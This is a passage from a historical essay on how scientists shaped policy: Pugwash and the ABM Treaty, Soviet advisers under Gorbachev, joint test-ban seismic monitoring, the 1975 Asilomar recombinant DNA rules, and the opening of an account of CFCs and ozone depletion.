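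Doubts about the technology are a more serious rival explanation. Soviet missile-defence projects had gone badly, and by the time of the negotiations the leaders may have concluded that nothing their engineers could build would make any military difference. If so, they could have accepted limits without believing that defences were destabilising, because they were giving up almost nothing in return for an arms-control agreement with the United States, which Brezhnev and Kosygin badly wanted. The surviving evidence doesn't show how pessimistic the leaders were, but Evangelista thinks enough optimism remained for the scientists' argument to matter.

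American officials made the same argument before and during the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks that produced the treaty, so Soviet leaders would have heard it without Pugwash, although they had more reason to trust it from their own Academy than from a rival's negotiators. Their use of the argument does not prove that they believed it, since they may have adopted the Americans' vocabulary to show that they were ready to negotiate. Soviet strategy was also moving from striking first towards deterrence during the 1960s, which made limits on defences easier to accept. Much of the pressure for that change came from the military.

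The case study judges it about equally likely that the leaders would have agreed to the limits anyway and that hearing the scientists' concerns was crucial. Even odds seem generous to the scientists, because American officials also made the stability argument. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Soviet leaders needed to hear that argument before they would sign, and a 50% chance that they would have rejected it if only Americans had made it. The chance that the scientists were decisive is then one in four. These numbers are guesses, but they show how much two uncertain steps can lower the odds. A one-in-four chance of having secured a major treaty would still be an excellent return on the money spent on conferences and travel, but it is much lower than a reader might expect from the case study's conclusion that Track II talks *can* have very large effects. Pugwash is also the most famous example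 of such talks, so it is weak evidence of how an ordinary series would do.

The American government had mixed motives as well. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that in negotiating the treaty, the Nixon administration pursued disarmament, stability and advantage over the Soviet Union at once. If so, neither government had to be fully persuaded by the scientists' theory to sign a treaty that matched it.

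### Velikhov and Gorbachev

The evidence for the 1980s is better, partly because several participants have published their recollections. On 23 March 1983 President Reagan called on American scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". His call began the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for missile defences in space that critics called Star Wars. A few months later the Federation of American Scientists received a letter from a new group in Moscow, the Committee of Soviet Scientists, chaired by Evgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist and an expert on powerful lasers. According to *Gorbachev’s unofficial arms-control advisers* (von Hippel, 2013), the committee recalled that American physicists had persuaded senior Soviet physicists in the late 1960s that missile defences would be futile and counterproductive, and asked whether the Americans had changed their minds. The letter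 is Soviet testimony that the earlier persuasion had worked, though the committee had reason to flatter its American readers.

Von Hippel, then the Federation's chairman, and Stone, its director, replied that their view had not changed. In November 1983 a group from the Federation visited Moscow. They did not know how well connected their hosts would turn out to be. "We had never heard of Gorbachev," von Hippel says in an interview with Tomoko Kurokawa (Kurokawa and von Hippel 2021, *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control PART3*). In December 1984 Velikhov accompanied Mikhail Gorbachev, then a younger member of the leadership, on a trip to Britain, and became his close adviser. Gorbachev took over as Soviet leader in March 1985.

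The Soviet Union had to decide whether to build a Star Wars of its own. In 1983 Velikhov led a critical review of Soviet plans for laser defences, and Garwin, the critic of Safeguard, briefed Soviet scientists on the weaknesses of the American proposals. In 1984 a group from Velikhov's committee recommended an "asymmetric response" of cheap countermeasures instead of a matching defence. In a September 1985 interview, Gorbachev called missile defence "sheer fantasy", and over the next two years the Soviet government phased out most of its own programmes. The experts clearly held this view before Gorbachev did and had access to him. But the review's conclusion was also the cheaper option, and an earlier official review had already identified the limitations of such systems.

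Until early 1987, Gorbachev refused deep cuts in missiles unless the United States accepted limits on Star Wars. Stone had told Soviet officials and scientists in Moscow in April 1985 that they had this backwards, because disarmament would itself destroy American political support for the programme. By the time Gorbachev separated the two issues, his adviser Alexander Yakovlev had urged him to do so, the physicist Andrei Sakharov was arguing publicly that Star Wars would collapse on its own, and a sceptical US Congress had restricted the programme to research and development. In December 1987, Gorbachev and Reagan signed a treaty eliminating all their land-based nuclear missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Stone turned out to be right, but too many people were making the same argument to tell whose advice persuaded Gorbachev.

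### The test moratorium

Nuclear testing is the clearest case of influence. On 30 July 1985 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the Hiroshima bombing, and would extend the pause indefinitely if the United States joined. The Reagan administration declined. Its spokesmen said that the Soviet Union had stopped only after finishing a new generation of warheads, that the United States needed tests for new weapons of its own, and that nobody could verify a ban.

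Verification depends on distinguishing the tremor of a small underground explosion from the many natural earthquakes. Explosions stand out better at higher frequencies. On 14 September 1979 a Norwegian seismometer array recorded a distant magnitude 5.8 earthquake and, at nearly the same time, a half-kiloton explosion about 4,000 kilometres away in Kazakhstan. The explosion had about a thirtieth of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The record shows only the earthquake between 1.2 and 3.2 hertz, but between 3.2 and 5.2 hertz the earthquake nearly vanishes and the explosion appears as a sharp spike. Von Hippel showed this record to Gorbachev in July 1986. Von Hippel described the blast as chemical in 2013, whereas *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) calls it a nuclear test, but the difference hardly matters for detection.

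Opponents of a ban replied that a country could cheat by setting off a bomb in a huge underground cavern, which would reduce its signal by a factor of 300, so that a 150-kiloton explosion might look roughly like one of half a kiloton. Von Hippel and colleagues think that factor is exaggerated. In any case, seismometers close to the test site would pick up much weaker signals than an array in Norway could, but the Soviet Union would have to admit foreigners to one of its most secret regions to install them.

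In October 1985 Velikhov met von Hippel at a conference in Copenhagen and suggested that private organisations do the monitoring. In May 1986 they held a workshop in Moscow, where Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, proposed jointly operated stations around the Soviet and American test sites. Velikhov had said in Copenhagen, "We do not need anyone's permission," but he spent a weekend seeking government approval before signing an agreement. American seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan with their equipment on 9 July.

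Gorbachev then had Velikhov explain the project to the Politburo, the party's highest committee, and many of its members disliked the project's one-sided openness. Afterwards Gorbachev asked Velikhov whether it should go ahead. Velikhov later told von Hippel that he had apologised and said the Americans were already there.

This account comes from the people who took the credit, and the Politburo anecdote is second-hand. Even so, it passes most of the tests for influence better than the ABM case does. The scientists had the idea before the government did, they took it to a leader who could act on it, and foreign instruments were then installed on Soviet soil. It is also hard to see who else would have proposed it, since the Reagan administration did not want a ban and much of the Politburo did not want the visitors. The case for their influence on the moratorium itself is weaker, because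 Khrushchev had declared a similar one in 1958 and Gorbachev may have needed little persuading to try again.

The monitoring had less effect on American policy. In August 1986 the House of Representatives passed a measure to halt all but the smallest American tests if the Soviet Union did the same, but the Senate did not agree. The United States never joined the Soviet moratorium, which ended in February 1987. Congress did not force a halt to American tests until 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. A treaty banning all nuclear tests followed in 1996, but the United States has never ratified it and it has not entered into force.

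### The paradox of state strength

The difference between Velikhov's weekend and Congress's six years illustrates an idea from Evangelista's *The paradox of state strength* (1995). A highly centralised state such as the Soviet Union gives outsiders few ways to reach decision-makers. Its government decides which scientists may travel and whom they may meet, and there is no opposition party or independent newspaper to take up a foreigner's proposal. But an adviser who persuades the leader may need to persuade hardly anyone else, because the leader can override objections from the ministries and the military. In the United States, almost anyone can find a sympathetic member of Congress, but that member then needs a majority in both chambers and usually the president's consent, while rival experts argue the opposite case to everyone involved.

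As the Soviet political system opened up after 1989, advocates of disarmament became freer to promote their policies there but, according to Evangelista, less effective at getting them carried out. This is the kind of comparison over time that Haas recommended, and it is more convincing than a comparison between two countries that differed in many other ways. It is still imperfect, because the Soviet economy and then the state were collapsing in the same years.

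A further difficulty is that leaders choose whom to listen to. Gorbachev and his liberal advisers wanted to end the arms race, so he would naturally have found Velikhov congenial. In October 1987 von Hippel and three European analysts wrote to Gorbachev in support of "nonoffensive defence", which meant reshaping armies so that they could hold ground but not easily seize it. He replied that their proposals were very much along the lines of his own thinking. In September 1988 an American group proposed that he withdraw 1,000 tanks from Eastern Europe without waiting for the West to do the same. That December he announced a reduction of 5,000. He was probably heading that way already, since he went five times as far as the group had proposed. His foreign advisers gave him a worked-out method and respectable support.

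Luck also played a large part. In 1983 the Americans hoped, but did not know, that their Soviet counterparts had influence. The same conversations might have had no effect if the party had picked a different leader in 1985.

### How independent were the Soviet scientists?

Western critics suspected from the start that Pugwash served Soviet aims. British officials at first regarded the conferences as communist front gatherings. In 1961 the staff of the US Senate's Internal Security Subcommittee produced a 139-page analysis of the conferences. It concluded that some of the founders had a record of supporting communist causes, the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. That June, according to a letter from Eaton, Senator Thomas Dodd said on television that the Soviet scientists were all political tools of an international conspiracy and that the Americans who met them were deceived.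 The letter is summarised in BRACERS's *Record Detail for 117528*, an entry in the catalogue of Russell's papers. The subcommittee's *Pugwash Conferences Revisited* (1964) returned to Soviet attempts to influence the conferences.

The critics were right about a lot. Fabian Lüscher's *Party, Peers, Publicity* (2020) shows from Soviet records that the Central Committee approved the four-man delegation to the first conference. One of the four, officially a translator, was also monitoring the meeting for the KGB. Within weeks the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, suggested exploiting the scientists' movement to reinforce Soviet demands for disarmament. The party ordered a press campaign, and by 13 August 1957, 198 scientists had signed a statement backing the latest Soviet proposal. In September more than 2,000 scientists and scholars gathered in Moscow, where a Nobel laureate said he was happy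 that the government shared their view of nuclear weapons.

Lüscher thinks the Soviet participants were still more than mouthpieces. He describes them as having at least two loyalties, to the party and to their fellow scientists, and telling each what it needed to hear. Aleksandr Topchiev, the head of the first delegation, reported to the Academy that there had been fierce political disagreements, which showed that he had made no concessions. He added that scientists from different systems could find a common language, which gave his superiors a reason to let him go again. The American physicist Victor Weisskopf thought that the Soviet delegates always spoke for their government, but that their closeness to it gave Western scientists direct access to Soviet policy-making.

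The charge that Western scientists served Soviet aims is wrong about missile defence, where the influence ran from the Americans to the Soviets. The argument against missile defence came from the Americans, the Soviet delegates resisted it, and it ran against what the Soviet military wanted. State control may even have helped the argument reach Soviet officials, since those who monitored the talks for propaganda purposes had to read or hear what the Americans said. The charge fits the 1980s a little better. In February 1987 von Hippel addressed a large audience in Moscow that included Gorbachev, and a member of Velikhov's committee made sure that he mentioned nonoffensive defence. Von Hippel writes that he knew the Soviet reformers were using him to provide foreign support for their proposals. But he agreed with the proposals. Judged by what the Soviet government gave in return, this was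 an alliance rather than co-optation, because the government went on to make the cuts.

Western governments interfered too, though less thoroughly. Evangelista and colleagues report that in the early 1960s the State Department forbade members of one official advisory board to pursue bilateral contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash. Once the British Foreign Office decided that the Pugwash conferences were useful, it tried to influence who went and what they said. Pugwash's success drew more interest from governments and reduced its independence from them.

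It also narrowed what the participants discussed. By the 1960s the American and Soviet delegates took deterrence as the starting point, and Japanese scientists, who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, objected. Kraft and colleagues cite Japanese criticism that this turned the balance of terror into an "axiom of peace". The complaint resembles Wilson's against the American advisers, and it is partly justified, because arguing for limits on defences so that each side can still destroy the other means arguing for keeping the weapons. But neither government was likely to listen to delegates who proposed anything more drastic.

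The limits were tightest for Soviet scientists who criticised their own government in public. Physics Today's *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and nuclear reductions* recounts that the authorities exiled Sakharov to the closed city of Gorky in 1980, after he denounced the invasion of Afghanistan to the *New York Times*. He had written to Pugwash in 1975, and he wrote again from exile in 1982 to criticise Soviet science diplomacy. According to *Two Letters to the Pugwash*, the second letter never reached the anniversary meeting he intended it for.

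## 1973 to 1982: Molecular biologists set their own safety rules at Asilomar

The molecular biologists who worried about genetic engineering in the 1970s had less need to persuade governments than the scientists who opposed missile defences, because the experiments were their own and the government agency that paid for most of them trusted scientists to judge scientific work. In July 1974 eleven of the biologists asked researchers around the world to stop certain experiments. The following February about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, and agreed on safety rules that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) adopted the next day. Informal networks of experts rarely succeed so quickly. But the danger turned out to be very small, and the people who wrote the rules were impatient to get back to work.

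### The feared hazard

Recombinant DNA is made by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to join DNA from a monkey virus called SV40 to other DNA and put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters and makes human cells in a dish look like tumour cells. Berg's graduate student Janet Mertz, whose experiments date back to December 1970 (Yi, 2025), described the plan on a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, was appalled and telephoned Berg. Bacteria carrying cancer genes might escape, settle in people's intestines and multiply there. Berg consulted colleagues and postponed the experiment that autumn, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), a history by the scientist who ran NIH during the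 later dispute.

The worry was plausible because some early polio vaccine, given to several million people, had contained SV40. At a smaller meeting at Asilomar in January 1973, virologists found no sign that the vaccine had affected cancer rates, but nobody had yet done a thorough study. Many molecular biologists also had little training in handling germs. They worked with viruses on open benches and sucked cultures into glass pipettes by mouth, with only a cotton plug to protect them.

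The technique then became much easier. In 1973 Herbert Boyer, of the University of California, San Francisco, and Stanley Cohen, of Stanford, used an enzyme that cuts DNA at particular points and leaves "sticky" ends, so that any two pieces cut this way will join. They put the joined DNA into *E. coli*, which copied it as it multiplied. *An Absolute Good?* (2025), a history in the Science History Institute's magazine *Distillations*, quotes Berg's remark that this "made it possible for anybody to do anything". Scientists began telephoning Berg for materials. He asked whether they had considered the dangers of their planned experiments and found that they hadn't.

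### A pause that held

Boyer described the work at a conference in New Hampshire in June 1973. The scientists there voted to send the National Academy of Sciences a letter asking it to study the hazards, and to make the letter public. The Academy turned to Berg, who gathered a few colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for a day in April 1974. As Berg remembered it, the geneticist Norton Zinder said that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do the experiments.

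Their own letter appeared in July 1974, and its signatories included Boyer, Cohen and James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure. They asked scientists everywhere to defer experiments that might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that linked the DNA of animal viruses to DNA able to copy itself in bacteria. They also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and proposed an international meeting for early 1975.

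The moratorium had no legal force. *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reports that many scientists resented it but everyone observed it. Berg and Singer helped to organise the 1975 meeting, so they were not neutral, but later writers have not produced a violation either. Compliance was easier because the field was small and the signatories were among its most eminent members. Some were giving up experiments of their own, including the MIT virologist David Baltimore, who set aside part of his polio research. The pause also had an end in sight, and the signatories had kept the list of deferred experiments short, partly so that others would accept it. The moratorium is therefore weak evidence that scientists would observe a long or open-ended halt.

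### Who decided, and how

Berg, Baltimore and colleagues' *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA* lists 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the news media. Other accounts give slightly different figures. The organisers invited people who were doing or planning recombinant DNA experiments, people the session chairmen wanted, and experts who could help assess the hazards. Berg settled the final list. Several participants were lawyers, and a few worked for companies, including Merck and General Electric. InsideHook's *Revisiting the Conference That Shaped Genetic Engineering* points out that public-interest groups took no part.

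Baltimore opened the meeting on 24 February by ruling out discussion of genetically engineering people or using the technique in weapons. Technical talks took up most of the next three days. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers, remembered scientists queuing for the payphone to tell colleagues at home about the advances they had just heard about. He says in Central Florida Public Media's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025) that the meeting was supposed to be about dangers, but most of those present were more excited about the experiments they hoped to do.

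The participants disagreed sharply about how strict to be. Watson had changed his mind since July and wanted the moratorium to end without detailed restrictions. In the group on animal viruses, only Andrew Lewis of NIH asked for stricter conditions, including safer carriers for the viral DNA. A day later the group agreed that experiments putting viral DNA into bacteria needed such carriers. Science for the People, an organisation of politically active scientists, sent an open letter asking for the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. The participants received copies but never formally discussed it.

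On the last evening the lawyers spoke. Capron told the scientists that they were not competent to weigh the risks and benefits of the experiments, because that was a decision for society. Roger Dworkin, a law professor, explained who might have to pay if somebody fell ill, and said the secretary of labor might gain authority over their laboratories. Berg said later that the lawyers "put the fear of God into the audience". The organisers stayed up most of the night writing a statement. By noon the next day the scientists had approved it by a show of hands, with only four or five people opposed. Cohen, one of the opponents, protested that he could not support a document without seeing its final wording. The scientists cared about safety, but they also wanted to settle the rules before someone else took over.

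### How the rules matched precautions to risks

The final version, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), set out two principles. Researchers should plan containment as part of every experiment, and they should match its strength, on a scale of four levels, to the estimated risk. Physical containment keeps organisms inside the laboratory. Biological containment, which the British-based biologist Sydney Brenner promoted at the meeting, uses bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. It also uses weakened vectors, the viruses or small rings of DNA that carry foreign DNA into the bacteria.

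| Risk | Expected hazard | Main laboratory precautions | Host and vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Well understood and very small | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | Ordinary |
| Low | A new type of organism, unlikely to spread or cause disease more readily | No pipetting by mouth, restricted entry, cabinets for work that creates airborne droplets | Ordinary until safer ones become available |
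| Moderate | Significant potential for disease or ecological damage | Gloves, filtered vacuum lines, air pressure kept below that outside | Weakened |
| High | Potentially severe | Airlocks, showers, changes of clothing, treatment of air and waste | Weakened and rigorously tested |

Under the Asilomar rules, a biologist who wanted to cut up all the DNA of a mouse and grow the random fragments in *E. coli* needed a moderate-risk laboratory and a weakened host. The organisers thought that DNA from warm-blooded animals was more likely than other animal DNA to harbour hidden viruses that could infect people. Suitable weakened hosts were still being developed in early 1975, so in practice she had to wait for one. Once she had purified a fragment, knew what it did and could judge it non-toxic, she could move it to a low-risk laboratory and an ordinary host. For frog DNA, she could use a low-risk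 laboratory from the start, with the safest host then available. The rules barred her from cloning toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous germs, and from growing cultures of more than ten litres that could make harmful products.

Physical and biological containment multiply each other's effect. In a hypothetical spill of a billion bacteria, if one in 100 million can survive outside the lab, about ten survive. If cabinets and filters also stop all but one in a thousand, only a million bacteria get out, and a bacterium would survive in about one such spill in a hundred. Berg and colleagues hoped that weakened host bacteria would make the experiments safer by many orders of magnitude, but the first such strains were hardier than their designers believed.

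Sorting experiments into levels was largely guesswork. Berg and colleagues admitted that estimating the risks would be "difficult and intuitive at first", and nobody knew whether foreign DNA would help or hinder a bacterium's survival in nature. They chose to start with strict rules and relax them as evidence came in.

### The NIH guidelines and their opponents

NIH's new advisory committee first met on 28 February 1975, the day after the conference ended, and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. NIH issued fuller guidelines on 23 June 1976. Scientists who ignored them risked losing their grants, so the guidelines had much of the force of law in universities.

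This is a clearer case of influence than the scientists' part in the ABM Treaty. The biologists identified the problem before NIH had any rules for it, and the agency then used their text. They made a little less difference than this suggests, because NIH already had a biohazards committee in 1972 and was asking outside researchers to agree to precautions before they received certain hybrid viruses, though some broke their promises. Without Berg, NIH would probably still have regulated recombinant DNA in some way, but more slowly and with less cooperation.

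NIH was now policing research that it paid for and wanted to succeed. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff called this an irreconcilable conflict of interest, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. Fredrickson had two sensible reasons for preferring guidelines to regulations, both of which suited the scientists. Scientists would accept guidelines more readily, and NIH could revise them faster.

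The public had little involvement until 1976, when Harvard University wanted to build a containment laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The mayor, Al Vellucci, suggested that the scientists might create an incurable disease or a monster, and the city council held a hearing that lasted until one in the morning. The council imposed a three-month moratorium of its own and appointed a review board of residents, including a nun, an engineer and a community activist. The board visited laboratories and heard more than 100 hours of testimony. On its recommendation, the city more or less wrote the NIH guidelines into local law. The board's review was the nearest thing to an independent check on Asilomar. People with no stake in the research reached much the same answer as the scientists, though NIH had already set the terms of the discussion.

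Congress became more involved in 1977. Representative Richard Ottinger proposed fines of up to $50,000 and imprisonment for breaking the guidelines. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted a national commission of 11 members, mostly non-scientists, to license laboratories. The National Library of Medicine counts at least twelve bills between 1976 and 1979, and *Distillations* counts sixteen by 1978. None became law. The National Library of Medicine attributes this to divisions within Congress, while *Distillations* emphasises scientists' opposition, which led Kennedy to abandon his own bill. The historian Susan Wright favours the second explanation. In *Molecular Politics* (1994), she titled her chapter on the subject "Derailing Legislation" and analysed biomedical research as an "affected industry".

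Berg was among the opponents, and told Congress that attempts to govern the content and methods of research would stifle creativity and drive young scientists away. The people who had first raised the alarm were now travelling around the country trying to calm those fears. By 1977 Berg was describing the whole exercise to a senator as "nightmarish and disastrous".

The evidence had also changed by then. A 1977 conference at Falmouth concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a dangerous germ, and in February 1978 Berg drafted a letter reporting more than 250 studies with no sign of harm. NIH relaxed its guidelines from January 1979, and a year later it moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern. Distillations says the guidelines became voluntary in 1981, but Fredrickson described them as still in force a decade later. Either way, they restricted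 little ordinary research by the early 1980s.

Haas expected the members of an epistemic community to change their advice when the facts contradict their beliefs, and the biologists did. This was an easy test, because the new facts released them from rules they disliked. Evidence that the experiments were *more* dangerous than they had thought would have been a harder one. NIH's committee had also become less insular. It took in lay members at the insistence of Joseph Califano, the secretary of health, education and welfare, and a former congressman became its chairman. Fredrickson had feared that lay members would not understand the science, but he later supported the change.

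### Did the meeting reduce a real risk?

Katja Grace investigated this in *The Asilomar Conference* (2015) for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI wanted to know whether the familiar story, in which scientists foresee a danger and avert it, was true. Grace used histories and documents from the period and interviewed Berg, Baltimore and the geneticist George Church, who did not attend the conference but had worked in the field since about that time. She also interviewed Alexander Berger, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, about what makes early work on AI risk look unpromising.

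Grace drew a list of discouraging features from that conversation and checked Asilomar against it. Like the risk from AI, the danger was fairly new and required complicated reasoning to assess, and nobody could safely learn about it by trial and error. But many leading biologists took the danger seriously, which she thought was less true of AI researchers in 2015. The biologists were also dealing with experiments that were already possible, and Grace found no sign that they had tried to prevent anything 15 or more years away.

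She concludes that the meeting probably did not avert the dangers it was called to address, because they hardly existed. Berg and Singer agree that the scientists who saw no risk turned out to be right, since millions of experiments have produced no documented hazard to public health. It is less clear whether anyone should have known this in 1975. Biologists knew from long experience that laboratory mutants tend to be weak, but they did not yet know how often organisms exchange DNA in nature. A small chance of a cancer epidemic justified a pause of a few months, even if most of those who paused expected to find no danger.

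If the danger had been real, the benefit of the rules would have depended on how bad a single escape would be. Grace imagines organisms escaping about once a month and precautions that halve the rate. If the organisms cause stomach aches, the precautions prevent half of the stomach aches, but if the first escape would destroy civilisation, they delay that by about a month.

She was also unsure whether the scientists would have stopped a large part of their field if it had looked dangerous. They forbade some experiments, but they cared about their careers, and some believed on principle that nobody should restrict science. Berg, Watson and Singer noticed colleagues who thought other people's experiments risky and their own safe. Even Pollack said he would probably have rationalised his fears away if his own work had been at stake.

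The lasting benefit was better laboratory practice, since newcomers to the field had to learn how to handle microbes. Two of Grace's four interviewees organised the conference, which may have made her account more favourable, and MIRI noted that nobody had independently vetted her conclusions. But the finding that there was little risk to reduce does not depend on what the organisers said. Asilomar shows that scientists can stop work together at short notice, but because there was little risk, it doesn't show that their rules would have contained a dangerous technology.

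### Scientists as judges of their own work

The conference still became a model, and AI researchers chose the same place for a meeting on their own field in 2017. Defenders of the original conference point to the unbroken moratorium and to rules that NIH, the main funder, could enforce. Companies also followed the guidelines, although NIH could not directly compel them to. Baltimore told Grace that everyone in industry obeyed, and Grace attributes much of this to social pressure. The National Library of Medicine writes that the Food and Drug Administration and other agencies used their powers to compel the few private laboratories involved. If so, industry's compliance is a weaker example of voluntary restraint.

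Defenders also count the absence of legislation as a success. Berg and Singer argue that flexible guidelines were better than a statute because officials could begin with strict rules and loosen them in time, whereas strict regulations often stay in place after everyone knows the risk is minimal. They were probably right about this technology, since a statute with criminal penalties might well have outlived the evidence for it. But the argument depends on the experiments having been safe. If they had been dangerous, a system that scientists could relax quickly, run by the agency that funded the research, would have been a poor safeguard.

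Critics object mainly that the people with the expertise to assess the experiments also stood to gain from them, and that the organisers included few specialists in public health or ecology who might have taken a different view. The organising committee wrote the statement, resisted voting on it and edited it again afterwards. Cohen and Boyer, by contrast, thought the atmosphere was so fervent that people who considered the experiments safe were afraid to say so. Either way, the near-unanimous vote probably exaggerated how much the scientists agreed.

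The critics also object to what the organisers left out. Robert Sinsheimer, a molecular biologist who took part, complained in 1975 that the meeting had not explicitly considered the wider social and ethical implications of the research, which might lead to the genetic engineering of human beings (recalled in Inf'OGM, 2025). Berg and Singer reply that the organisers left these subjects out deliberately, because there was little time and such applications were speculative and far off. Baltimore and Berg both told Grace that the meeting succeeded because it kept to scientific questions. They may be right that participants could not have reached a vote by Thursday lunchtime if they had also debated human genetic engineering. If so, their agreement is no guide to settling disputes about values. Leaving the subjects out also did not ensure that anyone else would deal with them.

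Wright, less charitably, calls the conference "an inherently political event" in an email quoted in Biosafety Now's *spineless again*. She says it was meant to support NIH's plan for voluntary controls, so its organisers had to exclude military, industrial and medical uses. Her claim that the conference was designed for this purpose goes further than the evidence, since the organisers doubted until the last morning that they would get any agreement. Weapons were still a serious omission. Cobb (2025) writes in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret biological weapons programme, and that members of the friendly Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in it. The American organisers could hardly have known this, and a discussion of weapons would not have revealed it. But it shows that trust within a community gives little protection when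 some members answer to a government with other plans.

The biologists already shared NIH's main aim, which was for the research to continue safely, so NIH did not need to co-opt them. The greater danger was something like regulatory capture, because the people being regulated supplied the rules, the advisers and the case against stricter laws. The public got real precautions in return, which the Cambridge board found adequate, but the scientists kept most of the power to decide what counted as a risk.

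### Commercial biotechnology

A few weeks before the conference, Berg was horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had secretly moved to patent a key genetic engineering technique. Cobb thinks that if this had become known, the attempt at self-regulation would have looked like a way of getting rich quick. The suspicion would have been unfair to Berg but not absurd, since Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976 to exploit the technique he had developed with Cohen. Genentech's share price doubled immediately when the company went public in October 1980.

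Berg came to believe that economic interests make another Asilomar much less likely. He told Grace that the prospect of commercial products finally ended interest in banning the research, and that publicly funded scientists should find common cause with the public before companies become involved. In a 2008 essay in *Nature*, he doubted that such a meeting could take place again. The astronomer Martin Rees agreed, citing commercial pressure, fiercer competition and a larger field.

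Grace found that after 1976 companies followed the guidelines more rigorously than most universities did, since they had more money for safety and more to lose from an accident. This seems compatible with Berg's view, because the guidelines allowed the work to go on. Under a moratorium, a biotechnology company would have lost its lead over rivals, and perhaps its investors, whereas the 1974 moratorium only delayed most scientists' papers by a few months. Money may therefore make it very hard to agree to stop, even if it does little harm to compliance with affordable precautions.

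By the meeting's fiftieth anniversary in 2025, doubts about letting scientists regulate themselves had become respectable. Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that self-regulation won scientists autonomy in the short run but eventually produced "reactive distrust" among the public. Michael Imperiale, a biologist at the University of Michigan, thinks it was right to gather the experts in 1975, when very few people could do such work, but now believes researchers should not be the only ones to decide. He finds it hard to imagine a repeat because the tools are now cheap and widespread. Baltimore still thought things would have been a lot worse without the moratorium and the meeting.

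That February about 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar to discuss the future of biotechnology. The organisers had deliberately invited many of the groups missing in 1975, including social scientists, activists, Indigenous people and researchers from China. Some participants wanted limits on "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules, which might evade immune systems. The group was too varied to agree on a single statement, so participants published 27 "entreaties", each of which needed support from only about a tenth of those attending. Cobb, who was there, reports that even this wider group hardly discussed experiments that make viruses more dangerous, although the organisers had proposed the subject.

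## 1972 to 1990: Ozone scientists and the chemical industry

In 1974, chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans, might be destroying the ozone layer. The chemists could not fix this by stopping their own experiments. CFCs were a growing business for some of the world's largest chemical companies, and the chemists had no power over them. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut CFC production, and in March 1988 DuPont, the largest producer, said it would stop making CFCs altogether. Haas treated this as a success for an epistemic community. Other writers think DuPont was replacing a poor business with a better one.

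### How one chlorine atom destroys many ozone molecules

Chemists working for General Motors identified CFCs as refrigerants in 1928. The gases don't burn and are barely toxic, so manufacturers found many other uses for them, from blowing insulating foam to cleaning circuit boards. In the 1960s and 1970s more than two-thirds of the world's output went into aerosol cans, according to the preface to Rowland and Molina's *The CFC-Ozone Puzzle* (2001).

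CFCs are also very stable. James Lovelock, a British scientist, built a detector that could pick up faint traces of them, and in the early 1970s he found that hardly any of the CFCs ever released had left the air. But in a 1973 paper quoted in *(R)Evolution of Refrigerants*, Lovelock and his colleagues saw "no conceivable hazard" in the chemicals.

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out where the gases would end up. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light is strong enough to do it. That is also where most of the world's ozone is. Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms to the molecule instead of two, and it shields the ground from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. Molina and Rowland argued in *Nature* in June 1974 that chlorine from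 CFCs would destroy it, by these steps:

1. Ultraviolet light breaks a chlorine atom off a CFC molecule: CFCl₃ + light → CFCl₂ + Cl.
2. The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
3. The resulting chlorine monoxide meets a loose oxygen atom and gives up its own: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

Steps 2 and 3 turn one ozone molecule and one loose oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen. They also use up an oxygen atom that might otherwise have joined an ordinary oxygen molecule to form new ozone. The chlorine atom comes out unchanged and can start again, which makes it a catalyst. The cycle stops when the chlorine enters a more stable compound such as hydrogen chloride, though later reactions often free it again. A common estimate is that one chlorine atom destroys about 100,000 ozone molecules before it leaves the stratosphere.

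Because CFCs last for decades, the amount in the air can rise even when production is flat. In 1986 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said that only an immediate 85 per cent cut in production would stop chlorine from accumulating. That implies natural processes were removing about 15 per cent of the amount industry added each year. A freeze on production, or even a cut by half, would therefore have left the total rising for years.

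### Research money and a campaign for delay

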